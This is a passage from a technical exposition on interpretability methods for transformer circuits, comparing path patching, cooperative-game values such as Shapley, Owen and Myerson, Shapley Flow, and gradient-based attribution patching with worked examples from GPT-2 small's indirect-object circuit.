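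Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups also made it respond more like the full model to the removal of the Name Movers. The gap between the two responses fell from 0.47 to 0.24. It was 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.50 after adding random heads. Adding heads chosen only by their effect after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18. But knocking out those heads matched the effect of knocking out the documented backups less closely, so a small gap doesn't show that a method has found the right heads.

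The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across 12 further tests covering four mechanisms, the average correlation between the scores and how much repair each head performed was only 0.123, though it was positive in 11 of the tests. In all eight other models tested, adding the selected heads to a circuit worked better than adding random heads, but in only five did it work better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads. The method also requires the researcher to know in advance which components to remove, and it finds backups only for those.

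## Path patching: edges and paths as players

Noising a head can change what every later component does, so the head's score combines its own effect on the output with the effects of changes in backups and erasers. Path patching separates these effects by corrupting only what the head sends to chosen receivers. The players of the game are then connections between components instead of the components themselves.

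### How path patching works

Wang and colleagues devised path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the output. A receiver can be the final residual stream or one of a head's three inputs. The queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and the values determine what it takes from them. To test how a sending head h influences a receiver, the experimenter takes these steps:

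1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted one, and store the activations from both runs.
2. Run the clean prompt again with h fixed at its corrupted output and every other head fixed at its clean output. Let the MLPs and the layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, recompute.
3. Save the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the saved input at the receiver, and let everything after the receiver recompute.
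5. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary clean run.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route from h to the receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so a "direct" effect here includes any effect h has on the receiver through MLPs.

Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 prompt pairs and used the heads they found in one round as receivers in the next.

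| Receiver | Senders with a large effect |
|---|---|
| Final residual stream | Name Movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0; also 10.7 and 11.10, which push against the right name |
| Queries of the Name Movers | S-Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 |
| Values of the S-Inhibition heads | two Duplicate Token heads and two Induction heads |
| Keys of the Induction heads | Previous Token heads 2.2 and 4.11 |

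Patching whole components would not have revealed this order. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a circuit where component A affects the output only through B with one where A affects the output directly while B reads from A and amplifies the signal. Ordinary patching can give the same result for both.

Noising and denoising can also give circuits with different connections. In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, an early head passes "Nobel" to a neuron that also reads "Peace". Denoising the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron restores the answer, because the head recomputes its output and passes the clean signal to the neuron. If the experimenter instead noises everything outside the circuit, the connection from the head to the neuron must also stay clean, so the circuit has three connections.

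### Direct, indirect and total effects

The backup model from the previous section illustrates the effect of freezing. In that model, the main head outputs 1, the backup adds 0.7 only when the main head's signal is missing, and the intact model scores 1.

| What carries the corrupted signal | Backup's output | Metric | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main head to output (direct effect) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Main head to backup (indirect effect) | 0.7 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
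| Both (total effect) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

When the experimenter corrupts only the first connection, the backup still receives the main head's clean signal, so it stays off. The main head is therefore credited with its full direct effect of 1, compared with 0.3 under ordinary noising.

GPT-2 small has a similar gap, since the three Name Movers have large direct effects but knocking them all out barely lowers the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues repeated path patching after this knockout, even head 10.7 had a positive direct effect. So freezing keeps other heads from changing during a test, but a direct effect still depends on which heads were intact beforehand.

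Direct and indirect effects add up in this example, but not in general. Let D, I and T be the drops from corrupting the direct connection, the indirect ones, and both together. From the definition of v,

T = D + I − J,

where J is the interaction between the two sets of connections when everything else is intact. If either set is enough by itself, D and I are both 0 and T is 1. If both are necessary, all three are 1.

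The same words have another meaning in causal mediation analysis, where the prompt is the cause and a head is a mediator. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, note that swapping one component's activation for its value on another prompt measures the "natural indirect effect" of the prompt through that component. This indirect effect covers everything the component does, including what Wang and colleagues call its direct effect on the output.

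Freezing isn't always desirable. When Wang and colleagues studied what the S-Inhibition heads write, they patched those heads' outputs and let the rest of the model recompute. They did this because later Name Movers and their backups depend on earlier ones, and path patching would have left out those interactions.

### Every path as a player

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalise the method from single connections to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to its input. Writing out the computation in full gives four occurrences of the input x:

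G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x.

Each occurrence is the start of one path. If we give each its own label,

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀,

we can corrupt one path without touching the others. Setting only x₃ to the corrupted input, for instance, tests whether f1 uses the output of f0. In graph form, this amounts to copying every component that feeds more than one receiver until the network becomes a tree.

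The tree is too large to build for a real model. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26^12, or about 10^17, paths, even without distinguishing token positions or the three inputs of each head. In practice, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use one corrupted prompt for all the corrupted paths, so their software can store and reuse repeated calculations.

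If every path is a player, v(P) is the metric when the paths in P start from the clean prompt and the others start from the corrupted one. Under counterfactual ablation, the component game and the edge game are both restricted versions of this game. Removing a component or edge corrupts every path through it, so a coalition of components or edges has the same value as the set of paths that avoid every absent component or edge. Patching one edge therefore gives its leave-one-out value in the edge game, but removes every path through that edge in the path game.

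Removing a component removes all its outgoing edges together, so its score need not equal the sum of theirs. If a component has two outgoing edges and the behaviour needs both, each edge has a leave-one-out value of 1, and so does the component. If either edge is enough, each edge scores 0 and the component still scores 1. Effects can also cancel, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' example of a layer that outputs roughly −x and so erases the input x that reaches the output directly. Corrupting either path alone changes the output, but corrupting both does not.

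To evaluate a set of supposedly important paths, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupt all the others and measure the average change in the output. They divide this change by the average change when every path is corrupted, and subtract the result from 1 to get the "proportion explained". If v is the negative of the average change, the proportion explained is the normalised faithfulness defined earlier, with a set of paths in place of the circuit.

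They applied this test to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B … A". In the standard explanation, the head's value input reads B directly, its query input reads the current A directly, and its key input receives from a previous-token head the information that B followed A. The test model had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. A score of 0 per cent meant that the explanation did no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter. Restricting one input at a time to its supposed paths left 64.1 per cent explained for values, 48.7 for queries and 53.3 for keys. Restricting all three at once left 28.2 per cent.

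The three separate losses add up to about 134 percentage points, but the combined loss is only 72, so the removed paths interact. The combined loss also shows how incomplete the standard explanation was for this model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then restored paths in stages. Including first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the proportion explained to 48.6 per cent, and adding a window of three recent tokens raised it to 55.2. One of the induction heads also tended to repeat earlier names regardless of what preceded them, and adding the paths for this behaviour raised the proportion to 73.5 per cent.

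### Splitting one player into two

Players have no natural size. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues split attention layers into heads and note that an activation can also be split into its projection onto a subspace and the remainder. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses singular value decomposition to separate directions within single heads that perform different functions. In head 9.6, a Name Mover, it found separate directions for distinguishing meanings, marking salient entities and starting a sequence.

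Splitting a node into its outgoing edges doesn't change what the model computes, but it can change how credit is divided. Suppose the behaviour needs only one of A and B, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Replacing A with its two outgoing edges, a₁ and a₂, creates a game with three players, in which B's value may no longer be ½.

- If A's contribution needs both edges, B gets the credit unless it comes last of the three, which happens in one third of orders. B's score rises to ⅔ and the two edges share ⅓.
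- If either edge is enough, the three players are interchangeable and each scores ⅓. A's edges now total ⅔.

The first split lowers A's total and the second raises it, although removing A entirely has the same effect as before.

The Owen value prevents this by respecting groups that the researcher specifies in advance. It puts the groups in random order and shuffles the members within each group, so nobody from outside arrives between two members of the same group. Naudot and colleagues write the weight of a coalition as a product of two Shapley weights:

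t!(m − t − 1)!/m! · k!(g − k − 1)!/g!,

where m is the number of groups, t the number of other groups present, g the size of i's group and k the number of its other members present. A coalition that contains only part of another group gets no weight.

With a₁ and a₂ in one group, there are four orders. A's group comes first in two of them and contributes the full value of 1 in each, whether one edge is enough or both are needed. Each edge scores ¼, so A's total is ½ again. In general, the contributions of a group's members telescope, so they sum to the Shapley value the group would have as a single player.

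| Value concept | A's edges, both needed | B | A's edges, either enough | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Banzhaf | ½ | ¾ | ½ | ¼ |
| Owen | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add-one-in | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The Banzhaf value also keeps A's total at ½, because the Banzhaf scores of two players always sum to the score they would have as a single player. Adding the two averages leaves only the difference between having both players and having neither. But B's score still changes, and A's total is not preserved when A is split into three, since three edges that are all needed would score ⅛ each, for a total of ⅜.

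The Owen value restores the original total only if removing all the parts has the same effect as removing the whole. Partly for this reason, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take every replacement from the same corrupted prompt. If the replacements for three copies of a component came from three different prompts, the next layer might receive a mixture that the unsplit component could never produce.

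Splitting is harmless when the game is additive. Wang and colleagues came close to such a case when they separated two signals in the S-Inhibition heads' output, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position. They patched in activations from prompts that inverted one signal or both. If we treat the signals as players and an inverted signal as absent, the four logit differences are:

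| Signals intact | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both | 3.55 |
| Position only | 1.77 |
| Identity only | −0.99 |
| Neither | −3.16 |

The position signal has a leave-one-out value of 4.54 and an add-one-in value of 4.93. The identity signal's values are 1.78 and 2.17. The interaction is only −0.39 out of a total effect of 6.71, so every value concept gives nearly the same result. The same heads interact strongly with others when whole heads are the players, which suggests that choosing the players well can do more to resolve a disagreement than choosing a value concept.

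### Choosing the groups

A researcher still has to choose the groups for the Owen value. Edges can equally well be grouped by sender or by receiver, and the two groupings can give different scores. In the version where A needs both edges, suppose a₁ and B's edge enter one component and a₂ enters another. If edges are grouped by receiver, a₂ can never arrive between a₁ and B's edge, so it never completes the behaviour. The scores become ¼ for a₁, 0 for a₂ and ¾ for B, even though a₁ and a₂ are interchangeable in v.

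The Owen value allows this because it requires symmetry only within a group. A further axiom, coalitional symmetry, requires interchangeable groups to have equal totals. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) also describes the configuration value, which extends the Owen value to overlapping groups and would let an edge belong to both its sender's group and its receiver's group.

### Values that use the graph

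Other value concepts take the graph into account. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of a modified game in which unconnected players can't cooperate. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) defines the worth of a coalition in this game as the sum of the values of its connected pieces. This requires v(∅) to be 0, because otherwise the sum would count the baseline once for every piece.

The Myerson value would add little to a game on all the heads of a transformer. Every head has an edge to every head in a later layer, so any coalition that spans two or more layers is connected. In GPT-2 small, only the 48,996 coalitions of two or more heads from a single layer, out of 2^144, could change in worth. Changing these could be misleading, because heads with no edge between them can still interact when later components add up their outputs. In the four-component example, where all the components are in one layer,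 B and D together would be worth 0.8 instead of 0.4, and each component's Myerson value would equal its add-one-in value.

The position value is closer to what circuit researchers do, because its players are the links. It computes each link's Shapley value and gives half to the component at each end. Meessen proposed it, and Borm, Owen and Tijs (1992) later developed it in *On the position value for communication situations*. *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, course material from Leipzig, compares it with the Myerson value for three players in a line who produce a value of 1 only when all three cooperate. The Myerson value gives each player ⅓, while the position value gives ¼ to each end player and ½ to the middle player, who belongs to both links. In a circuit, the position value would give a head credit for passing information between other heads.

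Searches found no use of the Owen or Myerson value on transformer circuits. The nearest applications are to other kinds of network. Lu and colleagues use both values for teams of language-model agents, with the agents' communication links as the graph, and *TN-SHAP-G* approximates Myerson values for the atoms of small molecules. *GStarX* (2022), a method for explaining graph neural networks, considers the Myerson value but uses a different one because of criticism of the Myerson value's fairness axiom, which requires that deleting a link reduce the values assigned to its two endpoints equally.

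### Shapley Flow

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to the edges of a directed causal graph. The method starts with every component at its corrupted value and explores the graph depth-first from the input, updating one component at a time. Whenever an update reaches the output, the method credits the resulting change to every edge on the path it just followed. Each edge's final score is its average credit over all the orders in which the search could take each component's outgoing edges.

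A coalition here is a list of updates instead of a set, because a component keeps its old value until a new message reaches it. The axioms include linearity and a null player rule for edges. Efficiency requires that, for every cut separating the input from the output, the scores of the edges crossing it sum to the total change. An edge must also have the same score in every cut that contains it. It follows that the credit entering a component equals the credit leaving it.

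Under these rules, the backup in the backup model never turns on if the search updates the main head first. If the search updates the backup first, the backup adds 0.7, which the main head later cancels.

| Edge | Main head first | Backup first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to main head | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Input to backup | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Main head to output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Main head to backup | 0 | −0.7 | −0.35 |
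| Backup to output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley Flow gives the edge from the main head to the output the full direct effect of 1, as path patching does. The main head's outgoing edges sum to 0.65, which is its Shapley value in the noising game. The backup scores 0, compared with its Shapley value of 0.35, because its inputs from the prompt and the main head cancel. Each component's score in Shapley Flow is thus the sum of its edge scores, a property that leave-one-out values don't always have.

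On a tree, the edges into the leaves receive their Owen values. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg designed the method for relations between a model's input features, and tested it on survival predictions from 18 measurements of 9,932 people, using a hand-drawn causal graph. The search follows every path, so it would be impossible to run on the full graph of GPT-2 small, but it could work on a small circuit that another method has already found.

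### Query, key and value as three players

A head has only three inputs, so an exact Shapley value over them is easy to compute. With these inputs as players, *Circuit Fingerprints* needs only eight coalitions per head. Writing v(QK) for the value with clean queries and keys and corrupted values, the score of the queries is

φ_Q = ⅓[v(Q) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(QKV) − v(KV)].

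Swapping the letters gives the formulas for keys and values. The three scores add up to v(QKV) − v(∅), the head's whole effect in this game.

The metric measures how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. The method finds that direction by running each answer word through the model by itself and subtracting one final activation from the other. This metric is different from the model's logit difference.

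In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, heads with similar roles had similar splits. Queries dominated in the Name Movers and keys in the S-Inhibition heads. The Name Mover result agrees with path patching, since the S-Inhibition heads act on the Name Movers' queries. The S-Inhibition result seems to conflict with it, because Wang and colleagues found that earlier heads influence the S-Inhibition heads mainly through their values, less through their keys, and not significantly through their queries.

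The two experiments measure different games. Wang and colleagues corrupted the signal from one earlier head at a time, recomputed everything after the receiver, and measured the model's final logit difference. *Circuit Fingerprints* corrupts a whole input channel at once and measures only what the head itself writes towards the answer. An S-Inhibition head affects the output mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, so this metric may miss most of its contribution. The studies also used different prompts and coalition weights, and neither varied these choices one at a time, so they don't show which difference matters most.

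*Circuit Fingerprints* also uses the split to score edges. It estimates what share of each input channel comes from each earlier component, then combines the shares using the Shapley scores as weights. On the faithfulness measure of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, where lower is better, the resulting IOI circuits in GPT-2 small scored 0.06, against 0.03 for edge attribution patching. In the three other models tested, the circuits matched edge attribution patching or did slightly better, without using gradients. But without a comparison with equal weights for the three channels, it isn't clear how much the Shapley split contributed to these results.

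## Attribution patching: slopes in place of measured removals

Measuring the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small takes more than 32,000 patched runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from gradients, using about as much compute as three runs. The estimates depend on activations partway between the clean and corrupted ones, which no coalition contains, so they only resemble scores in a cooperative game.

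### Two forward passes and one backward pass

Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the corrupted prompt. Let F(t) be the metric when we set the activation to a′ + t(a − a′) and recompute everything after it. Then F(1) is the metric on the clean run, F(0) is the metric on the noised run, and the component's leave-one-out value is F(1) − F(0).

Attribution patching replaces this difference with the slope of F at the clean end:

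F(1) − F(0) ≈ F′(1) = (a − a′) · ∂M/∂a,

where M is the metric and the gradient ∂M/∂a comes from the clean run. The estimate is exact if F is a straight line.

One forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives a′ for every component, and one on the clean prompt gives a. A single backward pass then computes the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation in the network, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of components.

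Neel Nanda proposed the method, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. A receiver r takes in the sum of earlier components' outputs, so a small change in what a sender h contributes to that sum has the same effect as a small change in r's input. The score of the edge is

score(h → r) = (a_h − a′_h) · ∂M/∂(input of r).

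Edge attribution patching averages these scores over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top k as the circuit.

The gradient with respect to h's output is the sum of the gradients at the inputs of all its receivers, so a component's attribution score always equals the sum of its outgoing edges' scores. Leave-one-out values do not always add up this way. If the metric multiplies the signals on two outgoing edges, so that F(t) = t², each edge has a slope of 1 at the clean end and the component has a slope of 2, but the component's leave-one-out value is 1.

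To estimate denoising effects, we run the backward pass on the corrupted prompt instead. We then multiply the gradient by a − a′ to get the slope at the corrupted end, which approximates the component's add-one-in value in the denoising game.

### Where a slope differs from a removal

With only one component, every value concept gives it the same score, F(1) − F(0). The slopes can be very different.

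| Response F(t) | Measured effect | Slope at the clean run | Slope at the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, 2t) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4t(1 − t) | 0 | −4 | 4 |

The first two responses define the same game, since both have v(∅) = 0 and v(N) = 1, but their slopes differ. Attribution patching is therefore not a value concept, because a value concept computes its scores from v alone. It is also not an average of marginal contributions. The only marginal contribution in the second row is 1, so any average would be 1, but attribution patching gives 0 or 2.

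These examples violate most of the axioms. The scores 0 and 2 violate efficiency. The component in the third row is a null player, but its slope at the clean run is −4, which also violates monotonicity because ablating the component never raises the metric. Symmetry fails for the metric t_A + min(1, 2t_B), because components A and B are interchangeable in v but their clean slopes are 1 and 0. Only linearity holds, because the gradient of a weighted sum of metrics is the same weighted sum of their gradients.

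The multilinear extension f also interpolates between the ablated and the intact model, but a component at ½ in f is fully intact half of the time and fully absent the other half, whereas in F it always outputs the midpoint of its two activations. The slope of f at the intact corner is therefore exactly the leave-one-out value, while the slope of F only estimates it.

The response min(1, 2t) shows saturation: the metric is flat near the clean run even though removing the component changes it. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as a known failure mode of edge attribution patching. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model is an extreme case. It has its minimum at the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every component scores 0. Syed and colleagues therefore used metrics such as the logit difference.

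They also checked their estimates against measured effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit suggested that attribution patching overestimates the effects by roughly a factor of two. For the worst outliers, the metric rose steeply as the edge began to move away from its clean value and then levelled off, so the slope at the clean run overstated the total change.

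Nevertheless, edge attribution patching recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did, averaged over three tasks. This doesn't show that slopes are better than measurements, because ACDC tests each edge after deleting others, so the two methods also differ in their coalitions. Syed and colleagues also point out that the hand-found circuits are imperfect. Using attribution patching to select edges and then running ACDC on them worked better than attribution patching alone.

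### Curvature and interaction are separate errors

Slopes can fail to add up for two reasons, which an example from economics separates. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) considers a firm whose spending on an imported good is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. We can divide the increase of 86 in several ways.

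| Method | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the final values | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Slope at the initial values | 1 | 44 | 2 | 47 |
| Shapley value | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |

The slopes at the final values total 130.5, far more than the actual change. Each slope still exactly equals the leave-one-out value for its factor, because a product is linear in each factor separately. For instance, putting the amount back to 4 lowers spending from 90 to 72, a drop of 18. All of the excess therefore comes from interactions between the factors.

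Attribution patching can thus go wrong in two independent ways. The metric may curve as one component changes, so that the slope misestimates the leave-one-out value. Components may also interact, so that even if correcting for the curvature gave exact leave-one-out values, they wouldn't add up to the whole behaviour.

### Integrated gradients and the Shapley value

Integrated gradients addresses both errors by averaging slopes along a path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method for input features, such as the pixels of an image. Suppose for now that no component feeds another, and let F(t₁, …, t_n) be the metric when each component i is a fraction t_i of the way from its corrupted to its clean activation. The score of component i is

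IG_i = ∫ ∂F/∂t_i (t, …, t) dt, integrated from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients moves all components together from the corrupted state to the clean one. The sum of their slopes is the rate at which the metric changes along this path, so the scores add up to F(1, …, 1) − F(0, …, 0), which makes the method efficient. With one component, the score is 1 for F(t) = min(1, 2t) and 0 for F(t) = 4t(1 − t).

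As Sarpong and Commey note, the formula is the Aumann–Shapley value from the theory of cost sharing. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed it for games with a continuum of infinitesimal players. Replacing F with the multilinear extension f in the same integral gives the Shapley value. F and f agree at the corners of the cube, where every component is either clean or corrupted, but they can differ along the diagonal.

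Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every choice of initial and final values if and only if F is the sum of a multilinear function, such as the firm's spending, and an additively separable one. An additively separable function is a sum of functions of one variable each, which may curve in any way. So the methods can disagree because of curvature in the combined effect of several components, but not because of curvature in a single component's own effect.

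The second kind is common in transformers, where heads add their outputs together before a nonlinear step. Suppose head A adds 2 to a signal x on the clean prompt, head B adds 1, and both add 0 on the corrupted prompt. The metric is ReLU(x − 2), which is 1 when both heads are clean and 0 otherwise.

| Score | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the clean run | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 2 |
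| Integrated gradients | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1 |
| Shapley | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Slope at the corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives the heads equal credit because neither achieves anything without the other. Integrated gradients gives A twice as much credit because A's output changes twice as far. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists proportionality among the axioms of integrated gradients but not among those of the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. Proportionality requires that when a function depends only on the sum of its variables, each variable's share is proportional to its contribution to that sum.

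The Shapley value gives A the same total credit as integrated gradients if we split A into two players that each add 1. The metric then needs all three players, so each gets ⅓ and A's parts total ⅔. More generally, Sun and Sundararajan note that if we divide each variable's change into ever smaller steps and take the steps in random order, the average credit approaches the Aumann–Shapley value under mild conditions. Integrated gradients is therefore the limit of the Shapley value as the players shrink from whole components to tiny pieces of activation.

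Integrated gradients can still give a nonzero score to a null player. With two components and the metric 4t_A(1 − t_A)t_B, every coalition is worth 0, but integrating along the diagonal gives A a score of −⅔ and B a score of +⅔. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses a dummy axiom that applies only when an input has no effect on the function. The axiom doesn't cover A, because A affects the function at intermediate activations, even though no ablation experiment would show this effect.

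### Efficiency when the inputs are interpolated

Real components do feed one another, so there are several ways to apply integrated gradients to a circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It runs the model on m blends of the clean and corrupted input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, and lets the rest of the network recompute. The score of an edge is

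(a_h − a′_h) · (average gradient at r's input over the m blends).

Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution patching on six tasks, and circuits from exact patching were sometimes better than both. Blends also make the Kullback–Leibler divergence usable, because its gradient is zero at the clean run but not elsewhere on the path.

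We can use the formula to check whether EAP-IG is efficient, starting with the edges that leave the input embeddings. The embeddings move in a straight line between the two prompts, and the gradients at their receivers sum to the full gradient with respect to the embeddings. With enough blends, the scores of these edges therefore add up to the metric's total change, as in ordinary integrated gradients.

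Deeper edges carry the same signal as earlier ones, so summing over all edges counts it more than once. If the input passes unchanged through two components in series, the three edges score 1 each, for a total of 3, but the behaviour is worth only 1. The sensible requirement, as in Shapley Flow, is that the scores across each cut separating the input from the output sum to the behaviour's value.

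EAP-IG doesn't satisfy even this weaker requirement. Let an input x move from 0 to 1, let component A output a = x², and let the metric be a². The single edge into A and the single edge out of A each form a cut, so each should score 1. For a very large number of blends, the scores are:

- input to A: 1 · ∫ 4x³ dx = 1
- A to output: 1 · ∫ 2x² dx = ⅔

EAP-IG scores the edge out of A too low because it multiplies the total change in a by the average gradient, even though a changes fastest near the clean end, where the gradient is largest. The scores also depend on the number of blends. With five blends, the edge into A scores 1.44 instead of 1 because the blends include the clean end but not the corrupted one.

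Neuron conductance, an earlier way of applying integrated gradients to hidden units, avoids the error at A. It multiplies the gradient at each point on the path by the rate at which the unit's activation is changing there:

conductance = ∫ ∂M/∂a · da/dt dt.

In the example this gives ∫ 2x² · 2x dx = 1. By the chain rule, the conductances across any cut add up to the total change in the metric. In a transformer, a sum over the heads of one layer must also include the residual stream's contribution, because the stream carries information past the heads and they don't form a cut on their own. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) also extends integrated gradients to internal neurons.

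Conductance satisfies efficiency but can give credit to a unit even when patching it doesn't change the metric. Suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1 between the two prompts, a hidden unit has activation a = 4x(1 − x), and the metric is a · x. The unit's activation is 0 on both prompts, so replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one changes nothing. EAP-IG gives the unit's outgoing edge a score of 0 because a − a′ = 0, but the unit's conductance is −⅔.

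### Correcting for curvature

The simplest way to estimate leave-one-out values with integrated gradients is to move one component at a time and let the others run normally. With enough steps, this recovers the exact effect of patching that component, but the compute required again grows with the number of components. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that ten steps per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

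They propose a second-order correction instead. Let δ = a′ − a be the change that patching makes. Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The correction adds the second, which a further backward pass can compute without constructing the whole matrix.

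For 4t(1 − t), the correction is exact. The slope at the clean run predicts that corrupting the component will raise the metric by 4, and the second-order term subtracts 4, leaving the true effect of 0. For min(1, 2t), the correction does nothing, because both the slope and the curvature are zero at the clean run. Dividing the path into five steps and correcting each one gives an estimated effect of 0.8, against a true value of 1.

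Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than to the nonlinearity of the patched component. For MLP neurons in three model families, the curvature of the full network was between 2 and 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave worse estimates than making no correction.

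The main comparison covers the five heads with the largest measured effects in each model. The errors below are percentages of the range of measured effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, one head at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
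| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too costly |

The one-step correction made Pythia's errors much worse because the patches were too large for a second-order approximation, and taking several steps fixed this. The large errors that remain for Pythia and Gemma are harder to explain. Integrated gradients should approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows, but its error on Pythia rose from 17.26 per cent with ten steps to 18.47 per cent with 35. Some of the error therefore probably comes from something other than using too few steps.

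Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small shows how much the errors can matter for a circuit. By measured effect on the IOI task it ranks 7th of 144 heads, but by attribution patching it ranks 27th, because the estimate of 0.174 is less than a quarter of the true 0.765. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. (Zhang and Wang call it a Duplicate Token head, but in Wang and colleagues' circuit it is a Previous Token head.)

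To find such cases without measuring them, Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the attribution estimate. Higher scores mean less reliable estimates. Head 4.11 scores 1.32, above their threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only about a third of those were real errors. The score would also miss a component whose estimate is wrong because of a change far from the clean run, since both terms in the score come from the clean run.

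There is a subtlety in computing the correction for many components at once. Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that takes one Hessian-vector product for all components together and reads off each component's share. By the definition of the product, component i's share is

½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, summed over all other components j.

The first term is the curvature that a leave-one-out estimate needs. The second adds half of i's pairwise interactions with everything else, as integrated gradients along the joint path would to second order. The shortcut therefore moves the estimate towards the Aumann–Shapley value instead of the leave-one-out value. In their tests on Mueller and colleagues' circuit benchmark, Zhang and Wang avoided the second term by computing the correction for each edge in isolation.

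### Correcting with a few measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching's errors on a single prompt have the same sign for many components. They measured a sample of components exactly, took the median error and added it to the estimate for every component they hadn't measured. They used their remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

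With 256 measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same time for measurements alone. The sample had to be representative, because taking the median error from only the components with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

A shared shift makes the estimates more accurate in size but doesn't change the ranking of the components that receive it. It also gives the same nonzero score to every unmeasured neuron that has no effect and no gradient, which violates the null player axiom in a new way.

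A component's errors also recur across prompts, so each component can have its own correction. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual completion, but increased it by 52 per cent on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that selection bias caused the increase, because they had measured components mainly on prompts where the estimates were large.

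### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes credit backwards from the output using a separate rule for each type of layer. The method, called relevance patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

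Most of the rules treat part of a nonlinear operation as a constant. An activation function such as GELU multiplies its input x by a factor that depends on x, and the rule holds that factor fixed. The coefficient is then the function's output divided by its input, which is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point instead of the curve's slope there.

Applying this idea to the one-component examples gives the right answers of 1 for min(1, 2t) and 0 for 4t(1 − t). This works because the corrupted activation is zero. If it were ½ in the min(1, 2t) example, patching would have no effect, but the estimate would be ½.

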